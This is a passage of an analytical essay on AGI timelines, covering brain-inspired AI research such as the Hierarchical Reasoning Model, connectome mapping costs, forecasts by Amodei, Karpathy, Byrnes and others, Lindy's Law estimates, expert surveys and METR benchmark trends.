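In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton drew a more general conclusion from 70 years of AI research. Researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps at first, but general methods that can use more computing power, above all search and learning, eventually overtake those programs. Sutton's examples include Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 mainly by searching through huge numbers of positions, and speech recognition, where statistical methods beat programs based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

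Optimists can use Sutton's argument to claim that a gap will close as computers improve, even if nobody understands the brain's solution. But Sutton was arguing against building in knowledge about the world, such as rules for recognising objects. He thought the contents of minds are too complicated to write down, and that researchers should build in only methods for discovering them. A learning rule copied from the brain would be such a method. He also noted that modern vision networks still use convolution, which came from Hubel and Wiesel's work.

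The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that convolution is evidence against the lesson, because people designed it so that the network wouldn't have to learn that an object stays the same when it moves. He added that people also design the rest of the network and that growth in computing power was slowing. Max Welling, a machine learning researcher, argued that general methods win when data is plentiful but built-in assumptions remain valuable when it is scarce. Welling's objection matters more for the remaining gaps, because several of them involve learning from little data.

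Other critics attack the comparison with aeroplanes, which optimists often use to make a similar point. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023) argues that pioneers of aviation did study birds, and that aircraft designers don't try to match everything a bird can do, such as flying through dense forest, whereas many AI researchers do aim to match people. The second argument is stronger because AGI must have such a broad range of abilities.

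The Algorithmic Bridge adds that engineers could abandon flapping wings only because they had aerodynamics, a theory that applies to both birds and planes. AI has no comparable theory of intelligence, so the essay concludes that researchers moved away from neuroscience too early. However, technology often comes before theory. Steam engines pumped water out of mines more than a century before Sadi Carnot founded thermodynamics in 1824. Language models have also improved enormously since the essay appeared, even though there is still no theory of intelligence.

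### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

It can be hard to tell whether a brain-inspired system works because of its resemblance to a brain. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, presented a small network, HRM, based on three features of the brain: a hierarchy of areas, different speeds at different levels, and connections that loop back. HRM has a fast module for details and a slow one for planning:

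- at every step, z_fast ← f(z_fast, z_slow, input)
- once every *T* steps, z_slow ← g(z_slow, z_fast)

HRM, a model with 27 million parameters trained on about 1,000 tasks, solved 40.3% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, which tests whether a solver can infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5%.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, then ran HRM on hidden puzzles and tested the parts of its design. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on these puzzles, a respectable result for its size, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. When the researchers replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the transformer scored within about five points of HRM. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of that difference.

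An outer loop, in which the model feeds its answer back in to refine it, mattered much more. One round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Wang and colleagues had also given a biological motivation for such loops, but ARC Prize notes that the outer loop resembles the Universal Transformer, an earlier design. The model also identified each puzzle by a code learned in training, so it couldn't attempt a puzzle whose examples it had never trained on.

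Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, got similar results at MIT when they removed the slow module and enlarged the fast one. The simpler model did as well as the original or slightly better, and it ran in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports that HRM often settles on the first stable answer it reaches, even if that answer is wrong.

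*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) dropped the biological motivation and used one tiny network, with 7 million parameters, for both roles. The network scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. But it kept two internal states, and merging them reduced its score on difficult Sudoku puzzles from 87.4% to 71.9%.

In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) used a single state whose parts change at many speeds, and let only the slow parts determine the answer. This model scored 3.8 points higher on the Sudoku test than their own version of Jolicoeur-Martineau's model. With a plain single state, the network solved over 99% of its training puzzles but at most 57.4% of new ones, so the slow parts seem to stop it from memorising. Working at several speeds, one of HRM's three principles, may therefore be useful after all, though not necessarily for the reason it is useful in a brain.

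The evidence is incomplete. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, added another level of loops to three such models and found no consistent benefit, but their training budget was so small that every version solved almost no puzzles. Still, anyone judging HRM by its description would have credited the hierarchy for its performance, and the hierarchy turned out to contribute little.

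### How fast neuroscience can supply answers

If AI needs more ideas from the brain, its progress depends partly on how quickly neuroscience can provide them. Researchers published the connectome of the worm C. elegans in 1986. They published the adult fruit fly's, which has roughly 500 times as many neurons, 38 years later, in 2024. The next goal is the mouse, which has about 70 million neurons, again roughly 500 times as many as the fly.

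The step to the mouse should be faster if costs fall. In the same interview with Patel, Marblestone recalled a report from the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that put the cost of a first mouse connectome at several billion dollars. E11 Bio, a group his organisation supports, hopes to cut that to the low tens of millions. The group uses light microscopes instead of electron ones. Light doesn't damage the tissue, so researchers can wash and stain a sample repeatedly to see which molecules are at each synapse.

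Marblestone cites the human genome as a precedent for lowering the cost of brain mapping. The first genome cost about $3 billion, and by his account the price then fell about a millionfold in ten years because companies competed and a new method read many fragments of DNA at once. Even so, a human brain is about 1,000 times larger than a mouse's, so technology that maps a mouse brain for $10 million to $30 million would cost $10 billion to $30 billion for one human brain.

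No one has a firm date for mapping the mouse brain. Marblestone wants maps of a mouse brain, the brains of several other mammals and the human steering subsystem, and said that finishing within ten years would take "a really big push" and low billions of dollars. He concedes that if AGI arrives in the next year or two, this work will hardly affect it. Earlier promises in neuroscience are a reason for caution. In 2009 Henry Markram said that scientists could build a detailed simulation of a human brain within ten years. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which he helped found, spent about €600 million and ended in 2023 without producing such a simulation.

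A finished connectome might not reveal how the brain learns either. The Transmitter's essay notes that researchers at OpenAI can look up every connection in ChatGPT, yet this hasn't quickly given them a deep understanding of how it works. Marblestone replies that researchers can describe a language model well by its design, learning rule, objective and training data, without tracing its circuits. He wants the same kind of description of the brain.

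Patel objected that we know those things about language models because engineers chose them, not because anyone worked them out from the weights. A connectome is more like the weights. Marblestone answered that a connectome would supply an enormous number of constraints at once, such as whether the front of the cortex connects to the hearing areas in the same way as it does to the visual areas. These constraints could rule out many theories of learning. But a connectome shows a brain at one moment, so it doesn't directly show how connections change, which is what a learning rule describes.

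### Copying a learner and understanding one

Steven Byrnes uses the same distinction between a learning algorithm and what it has learned to argue that we should expect AGI before a full understanding of the brain. In Karpathy's nanoGPT, for example, the main code for defining and training a language model is about 600 lines long, but the smallest version of GPT-2 that it can reproduce has 124 million weights. A programmer can understand the code in an afternoon, while researchers still can't explain most of what the weights do. Byrnes thinks engineers building AGI need only the brain's equivalent of the 600 lines, even if explaining every circuit in an adult brain takes centuries.

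Byrnes expects human intelligence to be easier to explain than the whole nervous system of a microscopic worm. People can list what intelligence has to do, such as hold a conversation or invent a machine. But a scientist has no practical way to tell whether a slight twitch in the worm is a side effect of some chemical or something that might save its life in a situation that arises once in many generations. A reader objected that Byrnes was comparing a few human abilities with everything a worm does. Byrnes agreed that the whole human brain is far harder to understand than the worm's whole nervous system, so his claim depends on AGI needing only those abilities.

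Supporters of this view point to cochlear implants, which restore useful hearing without reproducing the ear's anatomy. Surgeons have fitted them in hundreds of thousands of people. But scientists knew what the ear sends to the brain before they built a replacement, and the patient's brain learns to interpret the implant's rougher signal. Nobody has a comparable description of what the cortex's learning rule does, and a copy of that rule would have no other brain to make up for its errors.

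Another reader suggested that psychological experiments could reveal the algorithms without much neuroscience. Byrnes was sceptical, because adults' behaviour mostly reflects what they have learned and infants' behaviour mostly reflects inborn reactions. Temporal-difference learning is at least a partial counterexample, since it grew out of theories of animal behaviour.

The history of backpropagation is a more serious problem for Byrnes. Neuroscientists have known exactly how this successful learning rule works since the 1980s, but they still can't say whether the cortex uses it, so even a simple rule can evidently be hard to detect in a living brain.

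### The gaps that remain

These cases are poor evidence about the future because they are all successes. The gaps that remain may be the ones that were too hard to close. The list also leaves out ideas from the brain that did not improve AI. Counting only the successes makes neuroscience look more useful than it is and AI's remaining problems look easier than they are.

A fairer test uses a list written before the outcome was known. In 2017, Hassabis et al. named several abilities that AI still had to acquire, including an intuitive grasp of the physical world, learning from few examples, applying knowledge in new situations, and planning by imagining the future. They also discussed continual learning, which researchers had begun to work on. Nine years later, AI is better at all of these, but nearly every critic still lists learning from few examples and continual learning as gaps.

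Over the same nine years, AI went from playing Atari games to solving open problems in mathematics. The list was therefore a good guide to which gaps would last, but not to how much AI could do despite them. This is stronger evidence for optimists who expect to reach AGI without closing the gaps than for those who expect to close them.

A gap that has lasted for decades can still close. Convolutional networks went three decades without taking over computer vision, until AlexNet arrived in 2012. Their main obstacle had been a lack of fast chips and labelled photographs. Developers now have vastly more computing power and data, but AI systems are still weak at continual learning and at learning from few examples, so closing those gaps may require an idea that no one has had yet.

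## How forecasters turn missing features into dates

To forecast AGI, anyone who thinks AI lacks something essential has to estimate, without a formula, how long researchers will take to find an idea that no one has had yet. These forecasts range from 2027 to beyond 2050. People who agree about what AI lacks can still give dates decades apart because they make different assumptions about how research advances and what counts as AGI.

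### Five views of the gaps

| Forecaster | Do the gaps have to close? | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | perhaps not, since existing methods may be enough | a "country of geniuses in a data center" | early 2027 to early 2028 |
| Andrej Karpathy, October 2025 | yes | an agent one would hire like an employee | about 2035 |
| Adam Marblestone | unsure | an event that transforms the whole future | roughly ten years |
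| Steven Byrnes, June 2025 | yes, with a different kind of algorithm | AI that can build a billion-dollar company without human help | 5 to 25 years |
| Zador and colleagues | yes, for the abilities they want | research goals, not AGI | within 5, 10 and 20 years |

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagined millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can do whatever a person can do at a computer. At the start of 2025, he thought this was quite likely within two to three years, according to 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines*. A year later, his range still ended in early 2028, this time for a model that learns on the job.

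Other heads of AI companies shortened their timelines at about the same time. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AGI was probably three to five years away, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company now knew how to build it. 80,000 Hours attributes much of the change to the reasoning models o1 and o3. Those models still had fixed weights and needed enormous amounts of data. The executives shortened their timelines because AI had become more capable despite these gaps, which makes sense only if the gaps may not matter.

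In his October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy started from what agents lacked. He said they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer properly and didn't remember what people told them. Patel asked why fixing this would take a decade rather than one year or fifty. Karpathy answered that he had watched people make predictions about AI for about 15 years, and that the problems seemed solvable but difficult. When he averaged this out, he said, "it just feels like a decade to me."

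That experience includes an attempt that came too early. At OpenAI, Karpathy worked on an agent that was supposed to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It pressed keys more or less at random and earned rewards too rarely to learn from them. Developers now build such agents on top of language models, which already contain a great deal of knowledge about what is on the screen. More work on the early agent would not have helped, because it depended on another missing piece, the language model.

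Karpathy soon changed his mind about part of his forecast. In November 2025 he still wrote about 80% of his code by hand, but by December agents were writing 80% of it, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He complained that the agents made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* reports that in early 2026 an agent took 30 minutes to do a task that would have taken him a weekend three months earlier.

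By October 2026, Karpathy was saying that advanced AI could do in weeks what had taken some of the most experienced professionals years. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents that can tackle years* reports that he thinks most professionals still see only a modest benefit. He guesses that about 20 million people use the best public models for demanding work, and that only 5,000 have access to the strongest systems inside the laboratories. If he is roughly right, some of the disagreement about timelines comes from people judging different systems. He has been one of the insiders since May, when he joined Anthropic's pre-training team, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026). He therefore sees more than most people, but he also works for a company that profits when people expect rapid progress.

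These statements describe what agents can do now, so we can't infer from them whether he has shortened his estimate of a decade. He had also wanted agents to learn continually, which they still don't do. But he had called the agents of October useless as employees, and two months later they were writing most of his code. His intuition from 15 years in the field evidently didn't help him foresee a change that was weeks away.

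Marblestone based his ten-year estimate partly on other people's views. When Patel pressed him for his reasons, he said he would treat the podcast guests' views together as the range of plausible dates, and he asked what Karpathy's timeline had been. His own reason was that he was uneasy about how unlike brains LLMs look. He added that the event that transforms the whole future was probably still more than five years away. Treating his estimate and Karpathy's as two separate pieces of evidence therefore counts some of the same evidence twice.

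### Byrnes expects a late start and a fast finish

Byrnes's test for AGI is whether AI can write a business plan, found a company and bring it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without any human intervention. In June 2025 he wrote that existing AI couldn't do this. Groups of people manage it without outside help, so he thinks groups of AGIs should too. He expects that LLMs will never pass this test, whatever tools and further training developers add.

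Byrnes expects a new kind of algorithm, closer to the brain's, in "probably 5 to 25 years". He answers people who find that too soon by pointing out that LLMs didn't exist in 2018 and had reached GPT-4 by 2023, and that deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012. For those who find it too late, his example is the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians haven't proved despite a million-dollar prize, even though the proof may turn out to be short. These comparisons are good reasons not to rule out an early or a late date, but they aren't evidence for 5 or 25 years in particular, and Byrnes says that nobody knows when the new approach will come.

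He is more definite about what happens afterwards. He thinks that the new approach could go from seeming irrelevant to AGI to outthinking people in practically every field within two years, and perhaps within a single training run. He guesses that this step would take at most 30 person-years of research. The scenario *AI 2027*, which assumes that LLMs lead to AGI, puts it at millions. Byrnes reasons as follows:

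1. LLMs acquire useful abilities early because they imitate human text, and this also makes it hard for them to go far beyond what people already know.
2. A brain-like learner doesn't get that head start. Like AlphaZero, it has to work its way up from nothing, so for most of its development it does nothing that LLMs don't do better.
3. Anything that could stop such a learner above human level would probably have stopped it below human level.
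4. Once it is impressive at all, little therefore remains to be done.

The third step is the weakest. A learner could reach the level of a competent adult and then improve slowly, for instance because the next discoveries require long experiments. Byrnes answers that anyone who expects slow progress has to name a bottleneck that allows impressive results but then delays further progress for years, and he can't think of one. But nobody has seen this algorithm, so that is weak evidence that no such bottleneck exists.

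One of Byrnes's readers drew the opposite conclusion from his premise. The reader argued that LLMs are the only reason anyone expects AGI soon, so if they are a dead end, we must again wait for neuroscience, which has failed for decades to find the brain's algorithm. Another reader replied that computing power also matters. A training run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, perhaps as much as a brain performs in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later. Many small groups could then afford to try new algorithms at that scale. That reader didn't think such arguments alone justified more than about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years. This limit is sensible because cheap experiments help only people who have ideas worth testing.

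Byrnes has since revised how he describes LLMs, but not his conclusion. In June 2026 he added a note to Byrnes (2023), *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, saying that he regretted the word "plateau". He explained that LLMs might get better at some things indefinitely while staying bad at others that matter more, just as chess programs keep improving and no one expects them to take over the world. The analogy is fair, but it makes his view harder to test. Rising scores now count against it only if they come from tasks he says LLMs can't do, such as inventing a new field of knowledge and building on it for years.

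In a February 2026 interview, Byrnes admitted that he would probably have underestimated what LLMs could do by then if someone had forced him to guess beforehand. When the interviewer asked whether AI would take over 80% of salaried jobs within a few years, he bet against it, though without much confidence.

### A roadmap without a date for AGI

Zador and colleagues think that AI has to change its basic design, and they set out what researchers might achieve by drawing on the brain. Their goals for learning and for models of whole brains show what they consider easy and hard:

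| Years from 2026 | Learning | Computer models of brains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | networks with several memory systems that work at different speeds | a coarse model of the mouse brain |
| 5 to 10 | networks that start from compact developmental rules instead of random weights | a model of a primate's brain |
| 10 to 20 | agents that gather knowledge for years without getting worse | a working model of the human brain |

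They also want a supercomputer that matches today's large clusters on less than a kilowatt, again in 10 to 20 years.

They don't expect agents that learn for years until about 2036, but that doesn't rule out AGI before then. They give no date for AGI, and their dates apply to systems built on principles from neuroscience. Someone else could build a less elegant learner sooner, as Amodei's and Patel's dates for on-the-job learning imply. Google's Nested Learning already resembles the first goal for learning, though only in small models.

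The paper warns that five-year projections in fast-moving fields tend to be too optimistic, while those for ten to twenty years tend to be too cautious. If so, the advances in the table's first row may come later than predicted, and those in the last row earlier. The paper cites the Human Genome Project and the BRAIN Initiative, which both reached their long-term goals ahead of schedule. The European Union's Human Brain Project is a counterexample. A large programme is more likely to finish early if its goal is to measure something, such as a genome, than if it has to make something work that nobody understands, and the last row mostly lists goals that require the latter.

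### How new does the new paradigm have to be?

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander tries to calculate how far off AGI is rather than guess, as others had. He supposes that the sceptics are right and AGI needs a "new paradigm", a basic approach different from that of LLMs, and asks how much of today's AI would still be part of it. He presents the field's history as a family tree, with neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010 and the transformer in 2017. If AGI branches off just before the transformer, as Yann LeCun thinks, researchers need one more advance as big as the transformer, and a bigger one if it branches off before deep learning.

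Alexander estimates the wait using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. If the last comparable advance came *a* years ago, the chance that the next one takes more than *t* years is

P(wait > t) = a / (a + t)

The chance is one half when *t* equals *a*. There is a 25% chance that the wait is shorter than *a*/3 and a 25% chance that it is longer than 3*a*. Alexander gives the median and the early date for the first two advances below, and the other figures follow from the same formula:

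| Last comparable advance | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 25% chance of more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Networks of several layers | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

So even a sceptic who thinks AGI needs an advance as large as deep learning should allow a 25% chance that the advance will come within about five years. Alexander thinks the wait may be shorter, because there are far more AI researchers than before and AI will increasingly help them. He also expects little delay afterwards. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time building up the computing power they now have.

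His best point is that AI companies have little incentive to bet on a new approach while larger LLMs keep getting better, but would have one if that progress stopped. He expects that they would then spend a few confused months trying existing alternatives until one worked. A reader who had been persuaded by Byrnes's argument about continual learning wrote at Astral Codex Ten that this point changed their mind, because all the laboratories could switch to searching for new ideas at once.

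The essay rebuts the claim that "LLMs aren't enough" settles the matter, but it has serious weaknesses as a way of dating AGI. Its formula gives a 25% chance of an advance within three years and a 25% chance that it takes more than 27, so a pessimist can cite it too. The result also depends heavily on where AGI branches off. Alexander assumes that AGI will use deep learning, since that seems a reasonable way to imitate the brain's learning on a computer. Byrnes thinks AGI most likely won't use deep networks at all, because the brain's networks aren't deep in the engineers' sense. If so, the last row of the table applies, and its median is 59 years. Byrnes expects a much shorter wait, so he evidently doesn't trust the formula.

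One can also apply the rule to the age of the problem. Researchers have known for over 35 years that networks forget old tasks when they learn new ones. By Lindy's Law, there is an even chance that the problem lasts at least another 35. The rule doesn't determine whether to count from the last breakthrough or from the first failure.

A new paradigm may also fail to lead to AGI. The sceptics Alexander addresses already believe the transformer won't lead there. If each new paradigm had an even chance of leading to AGI, researchers would need two on average.

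François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, gives a reason to doubt that good alternatives to LLMs will be available. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). He complained that leading laboratories had stopped publishing their research and that LLMs were taking attention away from everything else. If he is right, companies that turned to the alternatives after LLMs stalled would find them underdeveloped. But a delay of only five to ten years gives little support to the view that AGI is many decades away.

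### Three missing pieces

Suppose AGI needs three pieces that nobody has yet, such as continual learning, better sample efficiency and a richer set of rewards, and that each takes five years on average. Suppose also that the waiting times are exponential, so the chance of success in the next month is always the same, however long researchers have already tried. This example and its numbers are invented to show how different assumptions affect the date.

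If researchers can start on each piece only after finishing the one before, the average wait is 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 years. If they work on all three at once and the pieces are independent, the first success comes after 5/3 years on average, because any of the three will do. The second takes another 5/2 years and the last another 5:

5/3 + 5/2 + 5 ≈ 9.2 years

Other assumptions give other averages:

| Assumption | One after another | All at once |
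|---|---|---|
| Three pieces | 15 years | 9.2 years |
| One piece | 5 years | 5 years |
| Six pieces | 30 years | 12.3 years |
| Three pieces, but each has an even chance of being unnecessary | 7.5 years | 5.8 years |
| Three pieces, and research goes twice as fast after three years | 9.0 years | 6.0 years |
| Three pieces, one of which takes 30 years on average | 40 years | 31.2 years |

If people work on all the missing features at once, adding three more of ordinary difficulty delays AGI by only about three years, while making a single feature much harder delays it by 22 years. So a long list of missing features is weak evidence for a late date unless they have to be developed in order, and it matters more whether any of them is exceptionally hard.

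An average also doesn't show how uncertain the date is. If researchers work on three missing pieces at once, there is a 25% chance that they will have them all within five years and a 5% chance that it will take more than 20. If they work on the pieces one after another, the chances are 8% and 24%. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the number of pieces and the difficulty of each, but disagree about whether AGI in five years is a serious possibility or a remote one.

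The real gaps probably fall somewhere between the two columns. Different groups are already working on all of them, but some depend on others, as Karpathy's early agent depended on language models. Similarly, a reader at Astral Codex Ten argued that companies would have little use for continual learning until someone also improved sample efficiency. An employee might need to see a task five or ten times, but a machine that learned on the job a hundred times more slowly would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations. But a single discovery about how the brain learns might fill several gaps at once, making the wait shorter than either column suggests.

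### What surveys asked

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 AI researchers for a report published in March 2025. According to *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Pessimists often cite this figure, but it shows only that most of these researchers thought something was missing, not how long they expected it to take to find. Byrnes could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI within ten years. So could LeCun, since he expects a new paradigm within a few years. The researchers also answered when reasoning models were only a few months old, and may have disagreed about whether those counted as a current approach.

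*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the dates that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave for AGI in April and May. The panel included experts and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Under the survey's strict definition, AGI had to do better than 90% of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The median panellist saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

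The experts' overall estimate of the chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer to 40% than 50%, because half of 80% is 40%, though medians from different questions don't combine exactly. The institute warns that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The wording of a question can affect a forecast more than anything the respondents know about brains. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked one group when machines would outperform people at every task without help, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked another group when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later. A similar survey a year earlier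 had put the first date at 2060. Surveys like these are a useful record of what researchers think is missing, but a poor substitute for an argument about when researchers will find it.

### Rising scores and open gaps

In 2026 AI improved rapidly on tests that many people had expected to remain hard for years. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI works on its own, measures how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos and measured at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks.

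The results on ARC-AGI-3 are more directly relevant to the gaps. This test puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to learn the rules by playing. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions. Its weights stay fixed while it plays, so this improvement in quick learning suggests that an optimist can expect learning in context to achieve at least some of what people do with few examples.

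Despite all this, the best models in October 2026 still didn't learn lastingly from their work, and they still needed vastly more training text than a child hears. Anyone who predicted in 2023 that these gaps would limit AI to short, familiar tasks was wrong. The weaker claim that the gaps would prevent AGI has not been refuted, but pessimists who make it have to explain why the gaps will matter at some higher level of ability when they have mattered so little so far.

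Continual learning offers a plausible answer. People don't learn much about a job in two days, so a task of 16 hours hardly tests whether a worker improves with experience. A task of several months does. If the length of task doubles every four months, the rate given in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), it grows from 16 hours to a full working year of 2,000 hours in a little over two years:

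log₂(2,000 ÷ 16) × 4 months ≈ 28 months

That would be in the summer of 2028. If the gap matters as much as Patel and Byrnes believe, the trend should slow before then, somewhere between tasks that take days and tasks that take months. If it doesn't, it will be hard to argue that AGI requires weights that change during use.

Pessimists also object that succeeding half the time isn't enough. If a model is equally likely to go wrong at every moment of a task, one that completes 16-hour tasks half the time would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of 14 minutes or less. This makes today's agents look much less like employees. But 14 minutes is only about six doublings short of 16 hours, so if the trend continues, a company that insists on 99% reliability has to wait about two years longer than one that accepts 50%. The objection is a good reason to distrust the earliest dates, but it doesn't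 support adding decades.

A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are mostly in software, come with clear instructions, and have results that a program or an examiner can check. In the February interview, Byrnes said that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on specialised training data and work especially hard on programming, so we shouldn't assume that other abilities have improved as much. Karpathy's experience fits this. The people who saw dramatic gains in 2026 were mostly programmers and mathematicians, whose answers a computer can often check, while other professionals saw modest gains. Few people have tried to measure how well AI can manage staff or keep customers over a year, and progress there may be much slower.

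### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI's progress at doing AI research matters most for timelines, because it could shorten the wait for every missing piece. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The same month, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, "is starting to happen across the industry". He was arguing that companies should coordinate to slow down, so he wasn't simply advertising. But Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work they led, and outsiders can't check the 26% figure.

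Even if it is accurate, 26% of the work doesn't make research 26 times faster, or even twice as fast. Suppose AI does a share *f* of the work in no time at all and people do the rest at their old pace. Research then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f)

With *f* at 0.26, research would go about 1.35 times faster, and the average wait in the illustration with three pieces at once would fall from 9.2 years to 6.8. With *f* at 0.9, research would go ten times faster and the wait would fall below one year. Most of the benefit comes at the end, when AI takes over the last parts that only people could do. Kokotajlo's early dates depend on reaching that stage soon.

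Pessimists expect those last parts to be the hardest. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities, and they had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two papers are a tiny sample, and newer models may do better. Still, the agents failed to judge what makes a result worth having, and finding a new learning algorithm requires that judgment too.

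Computing power also limits how much automated researchers can speed up progress, because they all share the same chips and a large training run takes weeks whoever plans it. This limit would hardly apply to the search that Byrnes describes, because he expects the missing algorithm to run on very little hardware. But he doesn't expect LLMs to find it. He groups them with search engines and programming libraries, which made researchers more productive without replacing them. Alexander thinks AI's help will bring the next paradigm sooner than Lindy's Law suggests. There isn't enough evidence so far to tell who is right. Agents do a growing share of the engineering, but no one has shown that they can come up with the kind of idea that the remaining gaps may require.
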